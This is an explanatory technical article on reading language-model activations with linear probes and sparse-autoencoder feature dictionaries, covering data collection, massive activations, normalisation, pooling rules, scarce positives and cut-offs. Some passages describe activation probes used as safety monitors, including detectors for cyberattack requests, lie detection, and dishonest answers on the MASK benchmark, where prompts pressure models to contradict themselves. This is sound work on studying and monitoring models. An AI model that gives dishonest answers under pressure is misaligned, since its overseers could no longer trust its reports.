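# Linear probes, feature dictionaries and automated labels for language model activations

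## Activations, directions and the two ways of reading them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To get these probabilities, it computes many intermediate numbers, grouped into vectors called activations. Training adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions, but nobody specifies what the activations should represent, so nobody knows in advance which of them encode what language a text is in or whether a sentence is true.

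Researchers use two fairly simple tools to try to recover that information. A linear probe tests an activation for one property that the researchers chose beforehand. A feature dictionary splits each activation into a few parts from a large learned set, and then a person or, more usually now, another language model has to work out what the parts represent. Both tools rely on the same guess about how models store information.

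### From a sentence to activations

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Suppose a tokenizer splits the French sentence "Le chat dort" ("The cat is sleeping") into three tokens, one per word. The model then looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. At this point, "chat" has the same vector as it would in an English sentence about a chat with a friend.

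A token's vector picks up context as it passes through the model's layers. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each token separately. Each layer computes something from the token's current vector and adds the result to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total of the embedding and every layer's output so far the residual stream. An attention layer can carry information from "Le" to "chat", so that the vector at "chat" no longer matches the vector for the English word "chat". Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may start with traces of both sport and animals and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier.

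An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. The list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers if each attention layer and the MLP layer after it count as one, so three tokens give 288 activations in the residual stream alone. Models of this kind pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in "Le chat" the activation at "Le" holds no information from "chat". To study a whole sentence, a researcher has to choose one token to read or combine the activations from several.

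Linear tools may not suit the residual stream, even though it is a sum. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that when someone adds a vector at, say, layer 10, every later layer receives a changed input and applies nonlinear functions to it, so the effect at layer 20 need not be simply related to the added vector. The note recommends judging linear methods by their results instead of defending them by citing the architecture, which seems right.

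### Properties as directions

A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations. Projecting an activation onto it means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. For the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (2, 1), the result is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, which is the activation's score along the direction.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model stores a property of the text as a direction, and the strength of the property as the distance along it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the hypothesis into the form that most later work uses. If a text has several properties with strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, its activation is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each d is the direction for one property. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes this sum as f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of A are the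 directions and z(x) lists the strengths for text x, nearly all of them zero. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear, so the model can use an arbitrarily complex computation to work out from raw text that a passage is sarcastic.

Researchers study directions in the residual stream because the individual entries of its vectors have no special status. Rotating the whole space, and the weights that read from it and write to it to match, changes every entry but leaves the model's behavior exactly the same. Inside an MLP layer, a non-linear function acts on each entry separately, so an individual entry, called a neuron, may mean something by itself.

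(A warning about vocabulary: the literature uses "feature" both for a property of the text and for a unit of a dictionary. It is safer to keep "property" for the first and "feature" for the second.)

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version, that models represent everything they use as linear directions, is false, because researchers have found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that models represent some properties as directions, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of those properties. Lee and colleagues recommend that every claim specify the model, layer, property and data it applies to.

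A small change in how researchers define a property can decide whether it looks linear. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes that tried to tell black stones from white reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% on the same network.

Zhang and McCoy (2026) raise a different problem in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. If an activation were just a sum of one vector per item, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would produce the same activation, yet small networks learn to copy and reverse digit sequences perfectly. They propose that models bind each item to its position before summing. They object to the simplest form of the hypothesis but not to probes or sparse autoencoders, both of which they derive from their alternative.

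A probe, however accurate, shows only that a property can be read from the activation. Finding out whether the model uses that property to produce its output requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes as expected.

### More properties than dimensions

A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and text surely has more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model uses extra directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between them.

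Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training tiny networks to compress five properties into two numbers and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the networks stored the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When each property was rare, the networks stored more than two.

If five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so a property at strength 1 along one direction also produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. This false reading is called interference. A threshold can easily remove a reading of 0.31, but if both neighbours of a direction are active at once, the false reading doubles to 0.62. This is why superposition depends on few properties being active together.

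Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions a model needs to store m properties when at most k are active at once. For a linear probe to read every property to within a small error, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and they prove that not many fewer would do. For a fixed k, the number of properties can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the requirement grows roughly with the square of k, whereas a non-linear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. A model could therefore in principle store properties as directions that no linear tool can read cleanly.

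Their analysis also distinguishes two vectors that people often confuse: the vector a property adds to the activation and the vector that best reads the property. Suppose that French adds (1, 0) and wine as a topic adds (0.6, 0.8). An English text about wine then scores 0.6 along the French direction, which is a bad false alarm. If we read with (1, −0.75) instead, the same text scores 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, while a French text still scores 1 whether or not it is about wine. So the vector a good probe learns need not be the direction in which the model stores the property, and "the French direction" could mean either one.

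Superposition would also explain why single neurons so often respond to unrelated things. If a layer handles many more properties than it has neurons, each neuron must on average serve several. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases in Pythia, a family of small public models. One neuron in the smallest model picked out "prime factors" almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text it also fired on "International Coven" and many other phrases. When they ran it over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were German words beginning "Schönhe", so anyone who read only those 20 would have concluded that it detected German.

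Groups of neurons did better than single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues added together the activations of three neurons that each fired on "social security" and on many other things, and the sum separated that phrase nearly perfectly from everything else. A weighted sum of neuron activations is a projection of the activation vector onto a direction.

### Looking for French

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model's activations register that a text is in French.

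To train a probe for French, the researcher collects passages in French and in other languages, marks each one yes or no (its class), and fits a constant and a weight for every entry of the activation. The score is the weighted sum of the entries plus the constant. It usually represents log-odds. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the same example, in which the log-odds that the output language is French are a linear function of the activation. The researcher doesn't have to work out afterward what the probe is for, because the choice of examples determines that at the start. But the examples may set a slightly different target from the one the researcher intended. If all the French passages come from parliamentary debates and the others do not, the probe may be detecting parliamentary debate rather than French.

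Gurnee and colleagues ran a strict form of the test, with probes restricted to very few neurons, on parliamentary proceedings in several languages. A single neuron was enough to pick out French. When they fixed one such neuron at zero in the smallest model, the model's loss (its prediction error) on French text rose by 8% on average, while its loss on other languages barely rose. In a model about a hundred times larger, the same change raised the loss on French text by 0.2%. This is decent evidence that the small model uses the neuron. But the French neuron also fired on French names in text that was not French, so it tracks something slightly broader than whether a passage is in French.

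A dictionary is learned from activations on a broad mix of text that is not sorted into classes. The usual method, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large set of directions so that adding a few of them in the right amounts rebuilds each activation. A feature is one of these directions together with its strength on every token. One feature may fire on French, or French may be spread over separate features for nouns, verbs and legal prose, or have no feature of its own. The researcher can find out only by looking at where the features fire, so features, unlike probes, need plain-language labels such as "text in French".

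*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives a conditional reason to expect such a blind search to find the directions the model really uses. It assumes that the data cover every combination of properties, and it considers only dictionaries that no other dictionary beats on both size and the number of active features. Any such dictionary either matches the true one or needs at least twice as many active features on some inputs. Favouring few active features would then push the search towards the true dictionary. The assumption is generous, though, because many combinations never occur in real text.

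### From early probes to a pipeline

Probes, automated labels and feature dictionaries were introduced separately. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) attached linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, which take readings without disturbing anything. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer tested. In May 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write and then score an explanation for each neuron of GPT-2. OpenAI released the results for all 307,200 neurons. A little over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority scored poorly. One likely cause was that neurons can respond to many things at once, and researchers found better units within months.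 In September, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) trained sparse autoencoders on small Pythia models and found the resulting features easier to interpret under OpenAI's scoring method. In October, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) did similar work on a one-layer transformer. One of its features fired on Hebrew script but was inactive on every neuron's strongest examples, so reading those examples would not have revealed it.

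Put together, these pieces make a pipeline with five stages:

1. Collect: run text through the model and save its activations.
2. Extract: fit a probe, or train a dictionary.
3. Label: have a language model, the explainer, describe each feature from examples of where it fires.
4. Score: measure how well the probe classifies new examples, or how well a second model, the scorer, can predict a feature's behaviour from its label.
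5. Reuse: apply the result to other layers, models, tasks or kinds of text.

A probe skips the third stage.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of a probe's performance. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose a probe for French gives three French passages scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four English passages scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The French passage scores higher in 11 of the 12 French–English pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

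Balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off. At 0.5, the probe classifies two of the three French passages and three of the four English ones correctly, so its balanced accuracy is the average of 67% and 75%, or 0.71. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 raises balanced accuracy to 0.875 without changing the probe or its AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5 on either measure.

Plain accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. On 10 French passages and 1,000 others, a detector that always answers "not French" is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Balanced accuracy can also be misleading. A detector that catches all 10 French passages and wrongly flags 2% of the others has a balanced accuracy of 0.99, but 20 of the 30 passages it flags are not French.

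## Collecting activations that can be reused

In the first stage of the pipeline, a researcher chooses texts, a point in the model, a layer and a set of tokens, then runs the model and saves the vectors. The researcher then rescales the vectors, divides the texts into training, validation and test sets, and records enough detail for someone else to reproduce the results. These steps are not hard, but mistakes in them tend to go unnoticed until much later, when a probe fails on new text or nobody can find a feature again.

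### Texts, recording points and layers

A probe needs texts of both classes that match in source, length and format. A dictionary needs far more text, from a broader mix. For its dictionaries, *olmo 3 7b think saes* recorded activations for about 20 million tokens per layer, in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens.

The natural places to record in each layer are the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. The residual stream is the usual choice because information from earlier layers may still be readable there. The other two contain only what one component added, so they are more useful for finding where a property comes from, for instance whether attention or the MLP at layer 5 first adds the information that a text is French.

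People who record a single layer mostly take one from the middle. Kramár, Engels and colleagues did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The usual reasoning is that early layers have gathered little context and the last ones mostly encode the next token, so abstract properties should be easiest to read in the middle layers. This is a sensible default, but layers of the same model can differ greatly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a single direction holds 10% of the variance after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh.

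In a layer sweep, researchers record activations from many layers, fit the same probe on each and keep the layer that does best on validation data. One pass of the model produces every layer's activations, so a sweep needs more storage but hardly any extra model time. Probes take so little compute to train that there is little reason not to sweep. Dictionaries take far more, so their builders often settle for a few spaced layers (7, 15, 23 and 31 in the OLMo case). *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained the dictionaries for all its chosen layers at the same time to avoid repeated passes.

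"Layer 7" is ambiguous. The output of OLMo's layer 7 is entry 8 in the list that the Hugging Face Transformers library returns, because entry 0 holds the embeddings. Using the wrong entry doesn't cause an error, but the probe performs slightly worse.

### Last token or all tokens

Only the last token's activation can depend on the whole text. Recording only that activation also takes much less storage, because 50,000 texts of 200 tokens each produce 10 million activations, of which only 50,000 are from last tokens.

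The last token is not always a good summary of a text. Delisle and Tan fitted classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on 20 dictionary features. On GPT-2, accuracy was 75% when the features were averaged over the text and 63% when only the last token was used. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 79% and 71%. (The averages used at most 64 tokens and the last-token version up to 128, so the comparison is slightly uneven.) Recording all tokens leaves the choice of pooling rule open, and a dictionary needs them anyway, so it would be hard to justify recording fewer unless storage is very tight.

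Before a chat model processes a message, software wraps it in a template, with markers for whose turn it is and often a standing instruction. The last token is then usually a marker that opens the model's turn, identical for every prompt. Activations at this marker can be useful, but a probe fitted there may fail at the last word of raw text, and vice versa. The template also changes the context of every token after it. Some templates insert the current date, so the same script can produce different activations on different days. It is best to use the template that will be used with the finished tool, and to save the token ids that the model received.

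Many tokenizers also put a start marker before every text. No token comes before it, so its activation is the same for every text and contains no information about them. This activation can also be extremely large.

### Massive activations

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens, often the first. Early MLP layers produce them, and they help create attention sinks. An attention head's weights over tokens must add up to 1, so when no token has useful information for the head, it can put its weight on the first token with little harm to its output.

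In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, 99.9% of the variance lies along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. A dictionary that reconstructed only this direction would explain 99.9% of the variance. The dictionary that Delisle and Tan trained explained 99.96%, but it left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

Choosing features by how much deleting them worsens the model's predictions can also be misleading. A dictionary can build one direction out of many different sets of features, as long as the parts perpendicular to that direction cancel. For example, (2, 0) is both (1, 1) + (1, −1) and (1, 3) + (1, −3). Each training run finds a different set. If one feature in a set is deleted, the perpendicular parts no longer cancel and the predictions get much worse, so the feature looks important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features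 had no match in a second run that differed only in its random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

The remedy, which Delisle and Tan call a bypass, has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation, and find the first principal component v (a direction of length 1) from the training data.
2. Replace each centred activation x by x − (v·x)v, which removes its part along v, and train the dictionary on what remains.
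3. Add the removed part and the mean back to the dictionary's output before passing it to the model.

In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred across runs, up from 4–39.5%. The reconstruction error outside the main direction fell by 34% in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models, so for most models the improvement is in which features rank highest.

The results for labels fit that reading. Delisle and Tan had an explainer label the 100 most important features and a scorer test the labels, then swapped the two models' roles. On Pythia-1.4B, the bypass raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.73 with one pairing and from 0.67 to 0.74 with the other. The AUROC barely changed for 100 random features. When the inactive examples came from places where a similar feature fired, the gains shrank, and with one pairing they vanished on GPT-2 and Qwen.

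On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores of the top features fell, from 0.84 to 0.74 with the first pairing. One possible reason is that Llama's massive activations occur almost entirely at the start marker, and "fires at the start of the text" is an easy label to get right.

Removing the main direction changed the accuracy of the 20-feature classifiers, averaged over four tasks, by less than one percentage point in every model. It changed the average accuracy of probes on the full activation by at most 0.2 points. So someone who only wants a probe can mostly ignore the problem, but it still matters for ranking dictionary features by importance.

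Other remedies require less work. If a dictionary already exists, leaving out the 1–4% of its features that point even slightly along the main direction makes the top 50 about as reproducible as the bypass does. Dropping the first token also works sometimes. It cut the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen, which has massive activations elsewhere. Dropping the start marker's activation is different from telling the tokenizer not to add the marker. When the marker was not added in Llama, the share was still 91% even after the first token was dropped.

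In Gemma-2-2B, dropping position zero of the array reduced the share only from 77% to 67%, whereas dropping special tokens reduced it to 15%. This is probably because the texts are padded on the left, so position zero is often not the start of the text. Finding the start marker by its token id is safer.

### Normalising

Subtracting the training mean and dividing everything by one constant is easy to undo. Other methods change more:

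- Scaling each activation to length 1 tames the massive tokens, but the original length is lost unless someone saves it.
- Whitening rescales the principal components to roughly equal variance. On Qwen, it cut the error outside the main direction by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its former value.
- Filtering drops tokens with extreme lengths. A GPT-2 dictionary trained this way did slightly better on ordinary tokens. On all tokens, its squared error was 3.5 times the variance, far worse than always guessing the mean.

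Anyone using a dictionary trained on filtered activations has to apply the same filter. For Qwen Scope, a set of public dictionaries, the developers removed extreme tokens but did not publish the cut-off. Delisle and Tan tried several cut-offs and found that removing about 0.8% of tokens was enough at early and middle layers. It is probably best to save raw activations alongside their normalisation constants and apply the constants on loading.

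### Saving or recomputing

A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes, so an activation of width 4,096 takes 8,192 bytes. *Llama Scope* (2024) gives the size of text as 2 bytes per token, so the activations from one layer are 4,096 times as large as the text. At the same width, ten million tokens take 82 GB per layer, or 2.6 TB for 32 layers. At width 2,304, 500 million tokens take 2.3 TB for a single layer.

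Saving activations saves time only if they are reused. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token. On a graphics card that performs 200 trillion operations a second, processing 10 million tokens takes 800 seconds. Reading the 82 GB of saved activations from a disk at 2 GB a second takes 41 seconds. For 50 variants of a probe, that means 34 minutes of reading instead of 11 hours of recomputing.

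Some teams that train feature dictionaries store activations, and others generate them during training. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google's researchers saved about 17 PiB (19,000 TB) and calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. The Llama Scope team lacked the infrastructure for that, so it generated activations during training and held them in a buffer, which it refilled and reshuffled whenever half had been used. Shuffling matters because training on neighbouring tokens from one document is unstable. The AI-text-detector project got a reasonably even mix from a buffer of a million tokens, which would take only 8 GB at width 4,096.

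*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that a dictionary can train on a modest set of activations many times over without losing quality, which weakens the case for enormous archives. For a dictionary of about 16,000 features and a budget of 1.28 billion tokens, the recommended buffer held 20 million tokens, replayed 64 times. It took 152.6 GiB, compared with 9.54 TiB for the full set. Replaying reduced storage at least eightfold in every configuration tested. For one or two layers, storing and replaying activations looks like the best plan. Streaming still makes sense when disk space is short or the text keeps changing.

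Very long texts are difficult to handle either way. When Kramár and colleagues trained probes on prompts of up to a million tokens, the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much as on short prompts.

### Splits and leaks

The split should come before anything else touches the data. Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between training, validation and test sets, and drew their ordinary user traffic for training from one Google product and for testing from another. Common leaks include:

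- Copies. The same text, or the same template with one name changed, lands in two splits. Delisle and Tan removed duplicates for their classifiers, including test texts that also occurred in training, and gave each split of their grammar prompts its own templates and words.
- Pieces of one document in several splits. Two tokens from the same article share a topic, an author and most of their context, so the unit to split is the document or the conversation.
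- Constants fitted on everything. The mean, the scale, the principal component and any selection of features should come from training data only.
- Choices made on the test set. If a researcher sweeps 32 layers and reports the best test score, the score is too high, because part of it is luck.
- Shared examples for labelling. The texts on which a scorer tests a label should not be the ones from which the explainer wrote it.

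### Recording software

For one small model, the Transformers library is enough. TransformerLens adds uniform names for recording points across models. Version 3.0, announced in April (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*), wraps the original Hugging Face model instead of reimplementing it, and supports 48 architectures. By default, earlier versions merged some normalisation weights into neighbouring weights and centred the weights that write to the residual stream, which preserves the model's predictions but changes its activations. Version 3.0 makes these changes only if the user switches on a compatibility mode, so a probe trained on activations from an earlier version may need that mode or a refit.

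NNsight lets researchers run their own code inside a model's computation, and nnterp's *NNsight Utils* provides functions for reading layer, attention and MLP outputs. SAELens, a library for training dictionaries, separates its training code from the code that supplies activations, so it can also train on activations from other sources.

More recently, developers have added activation recording to serving engines, the software that runs models for many users at once. The popular engine vLLM has had this built in since version 0.18.0. It writes one file per request with the token ids and the activations of the chosen layers. By default it saves only the prompt's tokens, and users should disable chunked prefill, a feature that processes long prompts in pieces, according to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* page. *vLLM Hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) presents a plug-in that lets users add their own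 recording and analysis code.

Another plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, was 8 times as fast as Transformers and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens at recording one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model. Its developers ran that benchmark on the cluster they had tuned it for, and a forthcoming version of NNsight matched its speed on one graphics card. vLLM-Lens also ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations on Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, in under five minutes. It is less flexible, however, because it reads only the residual stream.

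Schmitt-Ulms warns in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that different engines can give slightly different activations for the same text, which can cause bugs. Before moving a probe from one engine to another, it is worth recording activations for a few hundred tokens in both and comparing the probe's scores.

All this determines what to save with the vectors: the exact model version, the tokenizer and template, the token ids, each token's document and split, the recording point, the layer and how the software counts layers, the software version and any weight processing, the random seed, the normalisation constants, and the number format. The common float16 format cannot hold values above 65,504. One of Delisle and Tan's experiments on Qwen exceeded that limit, so they reran the experiment in bfloat16, which has a far wider range but keeps fewer digits.

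## Fitting a linear probe and testing what it found

A linear probe gives an activation x the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each entry of x and b is a constant. Finding w is quick once the activations are saved, but it takes more work to determine what the score measures, because a probe can be accurate for reasons its builder did not anticipate.

### Three ways to choose the weights

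The simplest choice is the difference of class means,

w = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the average activation of the positive training examples and μ₋ the average of the negative ones. There is nothing to optimise. A natural first choice for b puts the score of zero halfway between the two means.

The covariance-corrected form is

w = S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where S is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class means. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the weights along directions in which activations vary a lot within each class. Statisticians know this method as linear discriminant analysis.

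Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and searches for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the training examples and y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. The first part penalises confident mistakes. The second part, the regularisation, penalises large weights. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the setting C plays the role of 1/λ, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty.

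In the earlier example, French adds (1, 0) to an activation and wine adds (0.6, 0.8). If half the texts in each class are about wine, the class means differ by exactly (1, 0), so the difference of means recovers the vector that French adds. Using that vector as a probe gives false alarms on English texts about wine. Within each class, the activations vary mostly along the wine direction, so the covariance correction turns w towards a multiple of (1, −0.75), which detects French best because it ignores wine.

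Now suppose that 80% of the French texts and 20% of the English ones are about wine. The difference of means becomes (1.36, 0.48). An English text about wine scores 1.2 on it and a French text about something else scores 1.36, so the probe barely separates them. The corrected form still gives (1, −0.75), but only because some French texts are not about wine and some English ones are. If every French text were about wine and no English text were, no method could separate the two properties.

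Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared difference-of-means probes with logistic regression on LLaMA-2 models, using short true and false statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. They note that when a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression moves towards the one with the widest margin, which can tilt away from the direction in which the model represents truth. In their tests, the difference of means classified about as accurately, generalized to other datasets about as well, and changed the model's answers more when they used it to edit activations. They apply the covariance correction only to data from the training distribution, which makes sense because the correlations it corrects for may not hold elsewhere. The difference of means is therefore the better choice for steering, while logistic regression and the covariance-corrected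 difference of means are better for classifying text similar to the training text.

Regularisation matters because activations have so many entries. A linear classifier with a constant can separate any 4,097 points in 4,096 dimensions, however the classes are assigned, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. A training accuracy of 100% on a few thousand texts is therefore not evidence that the probe will work on new ones. When the classes are separable, the weights of a logistic regression also keep growing during training unless there is a penalty on their size. The corrected form needs regularisation too, because S has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Adding a small positive constant to each diagonal entry of S makes it invertible.

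C = 1 is a common default, but its effect depends on the scale of the activations. A researcher who rescales them should choose C again on validation data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tried values of C from 0.001 to 10,000.

More examples improve a probe's accuracy, but with diminishing returns. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe that sorts descriptions into ten emotions reached 58.7% accuracy with 80 examples per emotion, 61.6% with 160 and 63.6% with 320.

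If a linear probe is too weak, you can add products of activation entries to its inputs. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) did this for harmful prompts and gained up to 10% in accuracy on some categories with some models. A more flexible probe makes it harder to tell what came from the activations and what the probe computed, as the control tasks below show.

### From token scores to a text score

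A probe that reads every token produces a list of scores s₁, …, sₙ, and a pooling rule has to turn them into one. Kramár and colleagues give formulas for most of the common rules:

- Mean: (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n. Because the probe is linear, this equals the score of the average activation, so one stored vector per text is enough.
- Last token: sₙ.
- Maximum: the largest sⱼ.
- Moving average: mⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)mⱼ₋₁, starting from m₀ = 0. The text's score is the largest mⱼ. A usual value of α is 0.5.
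- Attention: a weighted average of the scores, in which token j has a weight proportional to exp(q·xⱼ). The vector q is learned together with w.
- Maximum of rolling means: the largest average over any k neighbouring tokens, for instance ten. This rule comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025).

Suppose ten neighbouring tokens in the middle of a text score +5 and all others score −1. In a 40-token text the mean is (50 − 30)/40 = +0.5. In a 10,000-token text it is (50 − 9,990)/10,000, or about −0.99, so a probe with its cut-off at zero would catch the passage in the short text and miss it in the long one. The maximum is +5 in both. The table gives results for the other rules and for a harmless 10,000-token text in which one stray token scores +5. For the attention rule, we assume each high-scoring token has 55 times the weight of an ordinary one.

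| Pooling rule | Ten high tokens, 40-token text | Ten high tokens, 10,000-token text | One stray token, 10,000-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Last token | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 2.00 |
| Attention | 4.69 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| Maximum of rolling means, k = 10 | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.40 |

Only the moving average and the rolling means detect the passage in the long text and score it well above the stray token. But the rolling mean depends on the high tokens being close together. If the ten high tokens were scattered far apart in the long text, the rolling mean would peak at −0.4 and the moving average would peak at 2.

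(The last-token row shows what happens to a probe trained on all tokens when someone reads only its final score. A probe trained on last tokens can do much better.)

Rules that take a maximum also raise more false alarms on longer texts. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the cut-off, and tokens behave independently, such a rule flags 0.04% of harmless 40-token texts but 9.5% of harmless 10,000-token texts. The validation texts should therefore be as long as the texts the probe will be used on.

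Whether a probe works at all can depend on how it pools activations across tokens. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions from the activations of its written reasoning. An attention probe reached 87.98% accuracy and a linear probe 31.85%, only slightly better than chance. The information apparently sits at particular tokens, and a pooling rule that treats all tokens alike misses it. Both probes used the same training settings, which may not have been the best ones for the linear probe, but settings alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

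### When positive examples are scarce

Someone training a probe to detect rare misbehaviour may have thousands of ordinary examples and only a handful of misbehaviour. They can train on everything or discard ordinary examples until the classes are equal in size. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared these options on two tasks. Probes on Gemma-2-9B detected spam in the Enron-Spam emails, and probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct detected dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure a model to contradict what it says without that pressure.

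With 1 to 10 positives, probes trained on all the negatives (1,750 emails or 340 MASK answers) did better than probes trained on balanced sets. For the five best kinds of probe, AUROC rose by an average of 0.045 on Enron-Spam and 0.055 on MASK. Recall (the share of positives caught) at a cut-off that flags 1% of negatives rose by 0.093 and 0.034. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC shrank to 0.000 and 0.007.

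The linear probes used class weights, which scale each example's loss so that both classes contribute equally to the total. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts as much as 350 negatives. Without these weights, a probe could achieve a low loss by giving every example a low score.

The benefit hardly transferred to other text. On SMS spam, using all the negatives raised the email probes' AUROC by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives but lowered recall by 0.031. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell. The extra emails may mostly have helped the probes learn what ordinary emails look like.

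They also had GPT-4o mini write new spam based on the real examples. For the five best kinds of probe, doubling the positives this way worked best, adding 0.026 to AUROC and 0.104 to recall, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance got worse, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another, and a probe trained on many of them can learn to detect the generator's style. Probes on dictionary features, however, kept improving at the highest ratios, while the kind that compares a text with the two class averages got much worse.

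These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers identified the five best kinds by their AUROC in the same experiments, and they removed emails that the model misjudged when asked directly. They also acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern model. Still, the advice to keep the negatives takes almost no effort to follow.

### Choosing a cut-off

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested on equal numbers of positives and negatives. This is reasonable for comparing probes, but it is little help in predicting how many of the texts a probe flags in use will be positive. Suppose that 1 text in 1,000 is positive, and that at some cut-off a probe flags 90% of the positives and 1% of the negatives. Among a million texts, it flags 900 of the 1,000 positives and 9,990 of the 999,000 negatives, so 900 of the 10,890 flagged texts, or about 8%, are positive.

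In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate π (the share of texts that are positive), the share of alarms that are right is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be right at the same recall. A validation set with 1,000 negatives is too small to confirm that rate, because it would produce only about one false alarm on average. With 50,000 negatives there would be about 45, which is enough for a decent estimate.

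A precision of 8% is terrible if each alarm blocks a user. It may be very useful if each alarm sends the text to a person or a more expensive model for checking, because the probe has cut the number of texts to check from a million to 10,890 and kept 90% of the positives.

Class weights affect the cut-off too. A logistic regression trained with them produces log-odds as if half of all texts were positive. Correcting for a base rate of 1 in 1,000 means adding ln(0.001/0.999) = −6.9 to the score, so a raw score of 0 corresponds to a 0.1% chance instead of 50%. The cut-off can also be chosen directly on validation data. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic.

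### A classifier that sees only the text

If the probe does well on held-out text, the first check is whether the activations were necessary. A classifier given only the words can often do nearly as well, in which case we learn little about the model from the probe's accuracy.

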